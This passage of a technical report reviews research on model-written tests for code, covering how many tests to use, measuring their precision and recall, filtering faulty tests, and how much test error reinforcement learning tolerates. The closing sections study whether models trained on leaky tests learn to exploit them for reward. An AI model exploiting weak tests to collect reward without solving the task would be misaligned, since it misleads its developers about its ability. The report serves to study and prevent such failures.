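Ma and colleagues directly measured the effect of adding tests. For each HumanEval+ problem, one model wrote 200 solutions and another wrote 100 tests. Each "test" was again a small batch of test cases, and a solution had to pass all of them. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of solutions and tests from this pool, chose the solution that passed the most tests, and checked it against the benchmark's own tests.

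More tests improved the choice of solution for every combination of models. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was 11% for solutions from Llama3-8B and 5% for those from the stronger Llama3-70B. More solutions usually helped too, but in one combination they lowered accuracy, perhaps because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong program that passes the tests.

Extra tests helped most on hard problems. The researchers removed problems for which none of the 200 solutions was correct, then sorted the rest into five equal groups by the share of correct solutions. The groups with the lowest shares gained the most. When nearly all the solutions are correct, even a poor suite will usually pick a correct one, so extra tests can improve the result only slightly.

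Using more tests can also make up for weaker ones. With one test per problem, Gemma-2-27B's tests were much worse for choosing solutions than Llama3.1-70B's, but with 100 tests per problem the two performed about equally. Ma and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's tests may be more varied.

When a single test from their own 8-billion-parameter test writer judged the solutions, 11.2% of the accepted solutions were wrong and 38.6% of the rejected ones were correct. With 100 tests, accepting only the solutions that passed the most, 16.5% of the accepted solutions were wrong and 22.7% of the rejected ones were correct. The larger vote kept many correct solutions that a single bad test would have rejected, but slightly more of what it accepted was wrong. A reward that requires passing every test would not get the same benefit, because adding tests makes it reject more correct solutions.

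### Counting independent kinds of error

A hundred tests that all catch the same bug are little more useful than one. Luo and colleagues measure variety by the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. They include only wrong programs and correct tests, and record a failure as 1 instead of 0.

Here are the four wrong programs from the earlier second-largest-integer example, in this form and without the wrong test T5:

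| Wrong program | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3: counts duplicates separately | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S4: crashes if there is no second value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S5: returns the maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S6: starts its running maxima at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the matrix has rank 4 and there are four independent error patterns. Column rank always equals row rank, so four tests are enough to tell all these programs apart. The redundant test is either T1 or T6, because their columns are identical.

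The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. An all-pass reward only has to reject every wrong program, which can take fewer tests than telling the wrong programs apart. For example, T2 catches S3 and S5, and T4 catches S4, S5 and S6, so these two tests reject all four wrong programs.

Luo and colleagues applied this to contest problems with known tests. The rank was below 20 for most problems and close to 30 for some. One problem was to find the largest and smallest values in a window that slides along a list. Its 96 wrong programs reduced to 8. One of the eight reserved too little memory for its queue, another too little for its input, and a third read each answer before adding the newest number to the window.

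Many sets of rows have full rank, so the researchers looked for the one with the least overlap. They measured the overlap between two programs as the number of tests both fail divided by the number at least one fails. Starting from a random set, they swapped programs in and out as long as this lowered the average overlap, then repeated the search from other starting points. The finished benchmark has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 each.

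A test suite's measured quality depends strongly on which wrong programs it is tested against. On a sample of 100 problems, one test-writing method rejected nearly 100% of all available wrong programs but only a little over 50% of a selected subset. Choosing 20 wrong programs at random inflated scores almost as much as using them all, because common, easily caught errors dominate a random sample. Drawing a larger random sample of solutions therefore does little to make up for a lack of variety.

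The rank also gives a rough guide to the number of tests. Luo and colleagues gave each problem as many generated tests as its rank, then two to five times as many. Doubling the number brought the largest gain in wrong programs caught, and further gains were small from about three times the rank. For a problem of rank 10, that suggests 20–30 tests. This estimate relies on correct tests, because tests with random results also raise the rank, so a high rank in an unchecked matrix may come from noise.

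### Solutions with identical results

Galanti and colleagues call a program's row of passes and failures in the pass matrix its test-outcome signature. If a correct program and a wrong one have the same signature, no method that uses only the test results can tell them apart, and both get the same reward in training.

Without T2 and T5, S1 and S3 have the same signature, because both pass T1, T3, T4 and T6. Ten more tests like T6 would not separate them, because that takes a list in which the largest number appears twice. If one test in 20 uses such a list, a suite of 24 tests has a 29% chance of including none, and a suite needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one. Far fewer tests would be needed if the model were asked for lists with repeated values. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* trains the test writer, rewarding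 it for tests that a wrong solution fails and the correct one passes.

Galanti and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when correct and wrong programs share a signature. They calculated the accuracy of an ideal selector that always picks the best signature but can't distinguish programs that share it. With 500 solutions per problem, its accuracy was 5.4–18.6 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The gap was largest on BigCodeBench, where many correct and wrong programs had the same results on the generated tests. CodeT was another 4.3–7.7 points below the ideal selector, so on BigCodeBench better tests could improve accuracy more than a better way of counting votes.

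### Running fewer combinations

Filling the matrix for 32 solutions and 50 tests takes 1,600 executions. The best–worst check takes 400 (32 × 10 + 2 × 40) if all 32 solutions run on ten ranking tests and only the top and bottom ones run on the other 40.

Using fewer executions makes the ranking less reliable. With ten tests and d = 0.5, the upper bound on the probability of misordering a pair is 29%, although with the pass rates of 90% and 40% used above, the actual probability is under 1%. Ten tests also allow only 11 different scores, so many of the 32 solutions will tie. More importantly, 30 solutions never run on the 40 held-out tests, which makes it impossible to compute leave-one-out scores for those tests or to notice that they accept a nearly correct program. Running the top three and bottom three solutions on the held-out tests recovers some of this information and brings the total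 to 560 executions.

Orlanski and colleagues tested a related shortcut for choosing the best program from a large batch. Their staged testing first runs each program on a few tests and discards any program that fails one. A reward model then ranks the remaining programs without running them. On CodeContests, the first ten tests eliminated 90–97% of programs. Overall, staged testing handled 11.64 times as many programs per second as running every test, with 8.26% lower accuracy.

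The next table gives results for programs written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is how often the top choice from 64 programs was correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 6.34% | 23 |
| One test, then majority voting | 15.72% | 132 |
| Ten tests, then majority voting | 17.12% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.06% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.69% | 3 |

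Most of the benefit comes from the first test. Running ten tests instead of one raised the cost of processing 100,000 programs by only $0.06, to $0.69, while running all the tests cost $28. Different random choices of which tests to run first worked about equally well.

Many of the programs that pass the filter are still wrong. With programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the false positive rate was 86.3% after one random test and 60.1% after ten. These figures are probably the share of passing programs that are wrong, since a filter that let through 60% of all wrong programs couldn't remove 90% of the batch. Orlanski and colleagues suggest running the full test suite on the remaining programs as a next step.

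Their filter relies on tests already known to be correct. With unchecked tests, a single wrong one could eliminate every correct program, just as it could deny them all a reward under an all-pass rule. Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass is therefore safer. Ranking also keeps the low-scoring programs that an elimination filter would discard, and the best–worst check needs one from the bottom.

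Execution times also vary greatly. In Orlanski and colleagues' measurements, ten tests took about 0.7 seconds, but a program stuck in an endless loop runs until the time limit. Suppose four of 32 programs loop forever and the limit is three seconds per test. On 50 tests, those four take 600 seconds of computing time and the other 28 take about 100. Dropping a program after its first few timeouts can therefore save more time than reducing the number of tests.

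### Budgets for easy, medium and hard problems

Using more tests for harder problems seems sensible, but it requires identifying those problems first. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the share of correct solutions from a model's internal activations, then used the predictions to divide a fixed number of tests among the problems. This improved accuracy on MBPP+ by at most about 0.5% compared with dividing the tests equally. They took their rule from work on allocating solutions and acknowledge that it may not suit tests.

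We calculated the budgets below for this report; they are not published recommendations. We chose them to give a 95% chance of having both a correct and a wrong solution, and at most a 5% chance of putting one such pair in the wrong order on the held-out tests. The budgets include fewer ranking tests than the bound requires, but the error for a pair stays below 5% if correct solutions pass 90% of tests on easy problems, 80% on medium ones and 70% on hard ones, while wrong solutions pass 40%, 50% and 50%.

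Even so, the top-ranked solution on a hard problem may well be wrong. With 3 correct solutions among 149 and those pass rates, a correct one ranks first without a tie only about three-quarters of the time. The row for ranking a correct solution above all the wrong ones uses Shi and colleagues' approach and shows how many tests would be needed to guarantee that ranking.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
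|---|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions that are correct | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Average discriminative power | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Solutions | 6 | 29 | 149 |
| Ranking tests | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Held-out tests | 24 | 67 | 150 |
| Executions with only the top and bottom solutions on held-out tests | 108 | 714 | 6,260 |
| Executions for the full matrix | 204 | 2,523 | 28,310 |
| Tests to rank a correct solution above all the wrong ones | 33 | 140 | 399 |

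## Testing the suite on solutions known to be right or wrong

Consistency checks compare tests only with one another, so they fail when most of the programs and tests share a misreading. One trusted solution is enough to correct this. In the earlier case where four of six programs counted duplicates separately, the best–worst check kept the wrong test, T5, and removed T2, the only test that caught the mistake. If we know that S1 is correct, we can drop T5, which rejects it, and keep T2, which accepts it. The five remaining tests all accept S1 and, between them, reject the other five programs.

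Few training sets have trusted solutions for every problem, but many have them for some. Contest archives hold submissions that official judges have accepted or rejected, software projects hold the fixes that their developers adopted, and people can label a small sample by hand. A developer can use these labels to find and fix or remove faulty tests, and to measure how often a consistency check passes a bad suite.

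### Precision and recall

He and colleagues treat a test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and wrong, and measure it with two standard quantities:

precision = correct programs accepted / all programs accepted

recall = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. In the earlier group of eight programs, the weak suite accepted both correct programs and three wrong ones, so its recall was 100% and its precision 40%. The suite with the wrong test accepted three wrong programs and neither of the correct ones, so its recall and precision were both zero.

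Unlike J, precision depends on how many of the programs are correct. If π is that share, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

A suite with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% has a J of 0.9 for any π, but its precision is 95% if half the programs are correct, 68% if one in ten is, and 28% if one in fifty is. A precision figure measured on a strong model's programs can therefore be far too high for a weaker model that is about to start training.

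Recall is worth recording for each problem separately, because averages over many problems can also mislead. An overall recall of 90% might mean that every suite rejects a tenth of the correct programs, or that one suite in ten rejects all of them and the rest reject none. In the second case, a tenth of the problems give no useful signal.

### Four ways to write an input

HARDTESTGEN, the pipeline that He and colleagues built, needs human-written solutions. They had at least one for 68% of the problems they collected, and they left out the rest. GPT-4o then wrote test inputs in several ways:

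- It wrote ten small inputs directly, modelled on the examples in the problem statement.
- It wrote a function that returns a random valid input, and the pipeline ran this function 20 times.
- For problems with a few possible answers, such as Yes or No, it wrote a separate function for each answer. Random inputs might nearly all have the answer No, and a program that always prints No would then pass.
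- It described flawed programs that someone might write, such as a brute-force search, and worked out when they would fail or run out of time. It then wrote a function to produce inputs of each such kind, which He and colleagues call hacking inputs.

Each problem got either the random inputs or the inputs sorted by answer, not both. GPT-4o also wrote a validator for each problem, a program that checks inputs against the stated limits, and the pipeline discarded any input that failed. The expected outputs came from human solutions, subject to the 90% agreement rule described earlier. The finished suites average 39 tests per problem and cost about $0.23 each to generate.

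Agreement between two people's solutions is better evidence than agreement between two samples from one model, because two people are less likely to make the same mistake. It is still not proof, since both solutions may contain a bug that the contest's own tests missed.

### Precision on easy and hard problems

To evaluate the suites, He and colleagues sampled ten programs from each of three models for 1,253 problems and got the true verdicts from official tests or the contest sites. The table shows precision as a percentage. Every column except the last uses programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

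| Difficulty | TACO's tests | Direct inputs only | With random or by-answer inputs | With hacking inputs too | Same full suite, GPT-4o's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4 | 88.3 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 76.0 | 44.4 | 53.2 | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 29.0 | 62.8 | 70.8 | 94.1 |
| 4 and above | 17.8 | 8.0 | 47.7 | 55.9 | 82.4 |

The direct inputs are close to what a developer gets by asking a model for tests. On the hardest problems, only 8% of the small model's programs that passed them were correct. The generator functions raised this to 56% and lowered recall by less than one percentage point at every level of difficulty.

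The same suites were much more precise on GPT-4o's programs, probably in part because GPT-4o solves more of the problems, which raises π in the formula. The kind of mistake also matters, because large generated inputs are especially good at catching slow programs. Running out of time accounted for 30.0% of the three models' wrong programs, compared with 14.9% of wrong programs by people.

On human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, TACO's tests had slightly higher average precision than HARDTESTGEN's (81.5% against 79.1%) but lower recall (80.8% against 93.0%). Which suite appears more precise can therefore depend on who wrote the programs being tested. He et al. also trained Qwen3-4B with each set of tests, and it did better with HARDTESTGEN's.

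Large inputs can also cause false negatives. On one problem about paths through a tree, HARDTESTGEN's tests rejected three programs that were too slow, but they also rejected the one correct program because the time limit was too tight for the machine that ran the tests.

### Slow programs as references

Model-written problems come without human solutions, so He et al. suggest using a brute-force program as the reference. A program that tries every possibility is often easier to write than one that finds the answer quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the brute-force program and ten functions that each produce one small edge-case input, and the brute-force program computed the expected outputs.

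An eleventh test uses the largest input the problem allows. The brute-force program can't finish on it, so the test has no expected output, and a solution passes if it prints anything within the time limit.

In one problem, the task is to decide whether two rows of cards, some of them wildcards, can be made to match. Claude couldn't solve it directly, but it could write a program that tries all seven permitted letters for every wildcard. Although the program is too slow for long rows, every expected output it gave for short rows was correct.

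On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 solutions each, these 11 tests accepted 17.7% of wrong solutions and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. For comparison, He and colleagues also evaluated tests from a method based on *ACECODER*, in which the model writes each input and output together and a stronger model's solution filters out the bad tests. The remaining tests accepted 32.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 2.6% of correct ones. J was therefore about 0.80 for the brute-force method and about 0.65 for the *ACECODER*-based method.

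A brute-force program can be based on a misreading of the problem, just like any other program. The eleventh test also accepts a fast program that gives wrong answers only on large inputs, for example because of integer overflow.

### Filtering tests, then solutions, then problems

As the earlier examples from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* showed, a test that rejects a solution labelled correct may be invalid or may have exposed a real bug. A third possibility is that the problem allows several answers. The researchers' pipeline deals with these possibilities in a fixed order. It starts with contest problems that have both correct and incorrect human submissions, and accepts a batch of 15 generated tests only if at least two verified solutions agree on all 15 outputs. Three filters follow:

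1. Tests. The pipeline drops tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions run out of time, then tests on which more than 40% crash or give a different output. The time-limit rule can remove at most 25% of a problem's generated tests, and the other rule at most 30% of those left. The worst tests go first.
2. Solutions. The pipeline runs every solution on the remaining tests. It removes "correct" solutions that fail and "incorrect" solutions that pass. It doesn't give them the opposite label.
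3. Problems. The pipeline drops a problem if fewer than five correct solutions remain, if more than 25% of the correct ones have gone, or if 5% or more of the incorrect ones passed. The last figure counts all the original incorrect solutions, so a problem can't look clean just because the second filter deleted its hardest cases.

The order matters because an invalid test could otherwise remove every correct solution. The caps determine which suites are worth repairing. If a suite has only a few bad tests, the first filter removes them and the problem stays. If it has more than the caps allow, the remaining bad tests reject many correct solutions, and the third filter drops the problem.

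These rules can miss a faulty test that would penalise a valid approach during training. Suppose the test rejects 20% of the correct solutions because they use that approach. The test stays because its failure rate is below 40%. The second filter then removes those solutions as if they were buggy, and the problem stays because it has lost less than 25% of its correct solutions.

Before any filtering, the researchers measured the effect of the generated tests on a sample of 257 problems. The mean share of incorrect solutions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the mean share of correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. On 34 problems, the pass rate for correct solutions dropped by more than 25 percentage points. On one problem, 15 of the 17 correct solutions failed, many of them because the inputs were too large. On another, the new tests caught 26 wrong solutions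 that the original tests had accepted. They rejected only three solutions labelled correct, and all three turned out to have bugs.

On the full dataset, filtering reduced 3,928 problems to 3,061 and kept 85% of the correct solutions and 69% of the incorrect ones. Stricter thresholds would give cleaner labels but favour easy problems. On subtle problems, the original tests miss bugs and the new tests cause disputes, so a strict filter removes these problems and keeps those whose tests were already adequate. Some problems can't be repaired. In a sample of 50, ten received no usable generated tests, and for four of those ten, the original tests accepted 12% to 61% of the incorrect solutions.

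Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, saw the same bias when they used model-written tests to select solutions for fine-tuning. As they raised the number of tests a solution had to pass from one to four, hard problems disappeared fastest. Losing hard problems can hurt the model's performance. In a separate comparison, models fine-tuned on a mix with more hard problems scored about six points higher on average than models fine-tuned on a mix with more easy ones. Comparing the spread of difficulty before and after filtering would reveal the bias.

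### Distinguishing and toxic tests

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied tests for bug fixes in real software, where each candidate solution is a patch, a proposed change to existing code. They used patches known to be correct or incorrect to calculate two rates for each problem. The distinguishing rate is the share of tests that separate the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. The toxic rate is the share of tests that pass incorrect patches but fail correct ones. In the earlier example with six programs, T2 distinguishes S1 from S3, T5 is toxic for that pair, and the other four tests give both programs the same result.

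For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for a few problems. So a suite of ten tests would typically have fewer than two that help choose between the leading patches and, in the worst cases, one that favours the wrong patch.

Many of the other tests had simpler faults. Some passed on the unfixed code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Others failed on the developers' fix, mainly because the tests had bugs or crashed. Anyone with both versions of the code can detect these faults by running the tests on the old version, which is known to be wrong, and on the fixed version, which is known to be correct.

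Jain and colleagues used their tests to pick the best of 26 patches rather than to train a model. Picking by tests gave a correct patch for 43.7% of problems, picking with a model that reads patches without running them gave 42.8%, and combining the two gave 51%. Toxic tests would do more harm in a reward that requires every test to pass than in a vote across tests.

### What human reviewers found

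The human audit by Gureja and colleagues covered 300 Python programs: 200 that had passed model-written tests and 100 that had failed. These tests were the simplest of the three kinds in the study, and the model wrote them from the problem description alone. Junior programming experts judged the tests and wrote their own, and two senior experts reviewed and extended this work.

Of the programs that had failed the model's tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. This suggests that the filter was discarding many good programs, although some of that 49% may have been incorrect, since the experts' tests could also miss bugs.

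The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 between junior and senior experts, but only 0.07 between the experts' tests and the model's. If the 49% and the 0.07 come from the same verdicts, about 57% of the programs that passed the model's tests also passed the experts', so passing the model's tests raised a program's chance of passing the experts' by only eight percentage points.

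The reviewers judged 21% of the model's test sets correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Kappa was only 0.09 even where they had confirmed that the tests were correct. Removing wrong tests, as consistency scores are designed to do, would therefore have fixed little of the disagreement. Like the earlier three-test suite that accepted S3 and S4, a correct but incomplete suite can get an excellent consistency score.

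Human-written tests also have faults. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in total. The organisers chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a verified version, but a year later, 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Reviewers may have missed these gaps because they had to imagine what the tests left out, whereas an unfair requirement is visible in the test itself.

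### Verifiers that accept only the expected solution

A contest problem usually has one correct output per input, but an AI agent that changes a booking or repairs a program can often succeed in many ways. The tests have to accept all of them. Developers usually call such a test program a verifier.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the verifiers on 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions that the models hadn't seen. Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected, depending on the model) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted). The main score adds these two rates and subtracts 100, so it is essentially J as a percentage. GPT-6-astra had the highest score, 62.1, when all the models used the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 66.2 with its developer's own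 software.

Acceptance, averaged across models, was highest on tasks that check which functions an agent calls, at 79.2%. It was 40.2% for software changes and 27.7% for tasks judged mainly by the agent's actions and the resulting state, such as the contents of a database.

The high rejection rates overstate how good the verifiers are, because a verifier that fails every solution also rejects every invalid one. In detailed records for nine models, a minority of verifiers failed every solution, and they accounted for 88–96% of the rejections of valid solutions. Running one known correct solution per task would have identified all of these verifiers.

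Yin and colleagues describe a banking task for which GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations. The list left out a harmless query that the task allowed, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used it. The model had tested the verifier on a solution without that query, and even that test failed because the model had used up its allowance for running code. For eight of the 16 faulty verifiers the researchers examined closely, the model had tried only solutions that the faulty rule allowed. For the other eight, none of the model's test runs had shown a complete valid solution passing.

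Accepting one correct solution doesn't show that a verifier is fair. The verifier must also accept solutions that differ in ways the task permits, such as a fix in another file or an optional setting left at its default. For contest problems, testers can check this by running correct programs that print a different valid answer.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency towards strictness. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, their own verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, while the official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong ones. The researchers instruct the model to judge results instead of methods, and to make each check as loose as it can while still separating right from wrong. When they removed these and related instructions, the model added more checks and rejected more correct solutions. Agreement with the official verdicts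 on a set of customer-service tasks fell from 0.787 to 0.250, measured by a version of kappa that counts missing verdicts as errors.

These scores are measured against the official verdict, so a generated verifier loses points when it correctly rejects a solution that an overly lenient official verifier accepts. Both groups therefore checked the official verifiers first, and Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

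### Deliberately faulty programs

When wrong solutions are scarce, a developer can make some by damaging a correct one, a technique called mutation testing. Zhang and colleagues deleted one line from correct patches, cut scripts short and corrupted output files. Yin and colleagues used partial solutions, near misses and changes that break working behavior. The developer knows where each fault is, so if a faulty program passes, they can tell which requirement the suite fails to check.

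A change meant to break a program may leave it correct. For example, the deleted line may only have made the program faster, in which case the suite should still accept it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people examine every case in which the suite's verdict contradicted the intended label.

Removing or weakening checks can also test the labelled solutions themselves. Yin and colleagues did this to the reference verifiers, one check at a time, and each of the 1,410 changes altered the verdict on at least one of their solutions. Among the six programs, with T5 already removed, removing T2 changes the verdict on S3. Removing T1 changes no verdicts, because other tests catch every program that T1 catches. Either T1 is redundant, or the sample lacks a program that only T1 would catch.

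Artificial faults are often easier to detect than the mistakes a model makes. Luo and colleagues found with contest submissions that common and obvious errors can make a test suite look much better than it is. The sample should therefore also include wrong programs written by the model that is about to be trained.

### Keeping problems with both passes and failures

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) turned open-source projects into training tasks by removing a feature and asking an agent to rebuild it. The original code serves as the reference solution. They accepted a task only if its tests failed in two runs without the feature and passed in four runs with the original code, all in fresh environments. Repeating the runs exposes tests with unstable results.

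A coding agent then attempted each task four times. A second agent judged whether each attempt met the description, compared its judgement with the test result, and flagged disagreements. The researchers rejected tasks if this review found a defect in the tests.

In a separate filter, a leading model attempted each task several times, and the researchers kept only the tasks it passed at least once and failed at least once. Ye and colleagues note that when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the results don't show whether the cause is the task's difficulty or a defect in its tests.

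Mixed results don't show that the tests are right either. In the shared-misreading case, the misleading suite that remains after the best–worst check gives mixed results, so this rule would keep the problem.

The outcome also depends on the model and the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four attempts in a row. With few attempts, the rule therefore discards many hard problems that have good tests.

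### An audit in order

A team preparing tests for training could combine these methods as follows:

1. Choose about 100 problems at random, with the same mix of difficulty as the full set. For each, find at least two correct solutions that take different approaches, and several wrong ones that include near misses and the model's own failures. For model-written problems, use a brute-force program on small inputs and have a person confirm that it follows the problem statement.
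2. Run the correct solutions first, since this is the cheapest way to find impossible tests. Read every rejection and decide whether the test, the time limit, the comparison of outputs or the label is at fault.
3. Run the wrong solutions. Record precision, recall and the false positive rate for each problem as well as overall, and note which kinds of mistake pass.
4. Run the consistency check on the same suites without using the labels, and count the faulty suites that it passes. If 80 suites pass and 12 of them are faulty, the true share is probably between 9% and 24%. If none of the 80 is faulty, it is probably below 4%.
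5. Filter the full set. Where trusted solutions exist, filter tests, then solutions, then problems, with a cap on each removal. Elsewhere, use the consistency check and expect it to miss faulty suites at about the rate found in step 4. Compare the mix of difficulty before and after.
6. Sample attempts from the model that will be trained, and set aside problems on which all of them pass or all fail. Read some from each group, repair the faulty tests, and save the sound but hard problems for later.
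7. Label a few dozen new problems from the filtered set and measure precision and recall again. The first sample is no longer a fair test, because its results guided the choice of thresholds.

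## How much test error training tolerates

No experiment so far supports a single cut-off for how low a suite's audited error rates must be before training starts, and the kind of error matters at least as much as the rate. Some models have learned well with a fifth of their rewards reversed, while others have collapsed because of false positives that were rare when training began.

### Reversing verdicts at random

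In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues deliberately corrupted the results of tests they trusted. They used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no properly marked code. They scored the trained models on 90 other MBPP problems, using the uncorrupted tests.

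In the main experiment, each group had the same probability f of a fault that reversed all its test results. The false positive and false negative rates therefore both equal f, so J is 1 − 2f.

| Fault rate | J | Mean reward after training | Change in points (95% interval) | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.900 | – | 81.4% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) | 84.1% |
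| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) | 82.7% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) | 81.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) | 75.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) | 55.1% |

The sharp fall comes between 30% and 40%. Both Zhang and Gupta and Joshi cite the study for a tolerance of 15%, but these results show no change at that level. The rewards are averages of the best checkpoints from four to six runs, and the last column covers only two runs per rate. Picking the best checkpoint can hide a late decline, so Plesner and colleagues also averaged two fixed checkpoints near the end of training. The loss was again under one point up to a fault rate of 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%, though the interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

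At a fault rate of 50%, the test results carry no information on average, yet the mean reward still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. This is probably because the faults did not affect the penalty for missing code, so the model could still learn to finish its answers in the right format. Learning the format probably also explains some of the improvement in the other runs, so the model's programming ability may be less robust to bad tests than its mean reward.

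The experiment also compared four ways of spreading a 10% error rate across the pass matrix. The table shows the mean reward at the end of training for Qwen3-8B and for GLM4-9B, another open model of similar size.

| What each fault reverses | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
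| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Faults that hit individual programs did more damage than faults that hit the whole group. With 16 programs in a group, a 10% chance of error per program gives 81% of groups at least one wrong verdict, while a group-wide fault with the same probability affects only 10% of groups. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the ranking of the faults is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

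The pattern in the third row looks most like a wrong test, since it changes one column of the matrix for every program. It did little harm here because the reward was the fraction of tests passed, and correct programs still scored higher on the two tests that weren't reversed. It would do much more harm under the all-pass rule, and a real wrong test would be wrong every time the problem came up.

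Plesner and colleagues also changed top-p, a sampling setting that excludes the least likely continuations. Lowering it from 1.00 to 0.95 with perfect tests cut Qwen3-8B's best reward from 0.900 to 0.829, almost as large a loss as a 40% fault rate caused. In a small check with only one run per condition, they trained the same model on graduate-level science questions. It scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training, and 60.3% after training with a 30% fault rate.

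Errors that depended on the program had a different effect. The researchers replaced the test runs with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best reward was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and fell to 0.652, even though the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted many more incorrect results. Each judge saw only the programs of the model being trained with it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

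### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures the effect of persistent errors by training models on the errors already in MBPP's own tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, as the reward. The other replaced them with the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, 250 training problems, eight programs per problem, 400 steps and five runs per set. Zhang then scored all the models with extra tests on 292 problems outside the training set, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+.

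The models trained on the larger suites finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points from using the small suites. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so the small suites met this criterion.

Models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training, but there was almost no difference in ability. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs under written rules and judged 47.6% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, used inputs the problem didn't allow, or hit a time limit. By that estimate, only about 7% of rewards went to wrong programs.

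The result offers limited reassurance because training improved both sets of models by only 2.3–2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6–1.7 on HumanEval+. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be at least a third of the average improvement, and the 1.5-point margin would have allowed a loss of well over half of it. The extra tests also have errors, so the experiment compares two imperfect suites.

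Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. A large share of the reward again went to false positives on the same kinds of problems. For Llama, the results on MBPP alone were too variable to rule out a loss of 1.5 points. Zhang also ran both models for 800 steps, in case 400 was too few for them to learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow. This evidence is weaker for Llama, because a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in its runs.

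The results conflict on held-out problems whose original tests were leaky. After training on the original tests, the first model scored 1.6 points lower on these problems, deepseek-coder scored 1.4 points higher, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as exploratory.

### Why persistent errors stayed contained

Random faults average out, which explains why Plesner and colleagues' models could learn despite so many of them, but averaging can't explain Zhang's result. The false positives in Zhang's runs persisted, making up 14.5% of rewards in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

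The weak tests seem to have done little harm because the mistakes they failed to correct were ones the models already made before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives.

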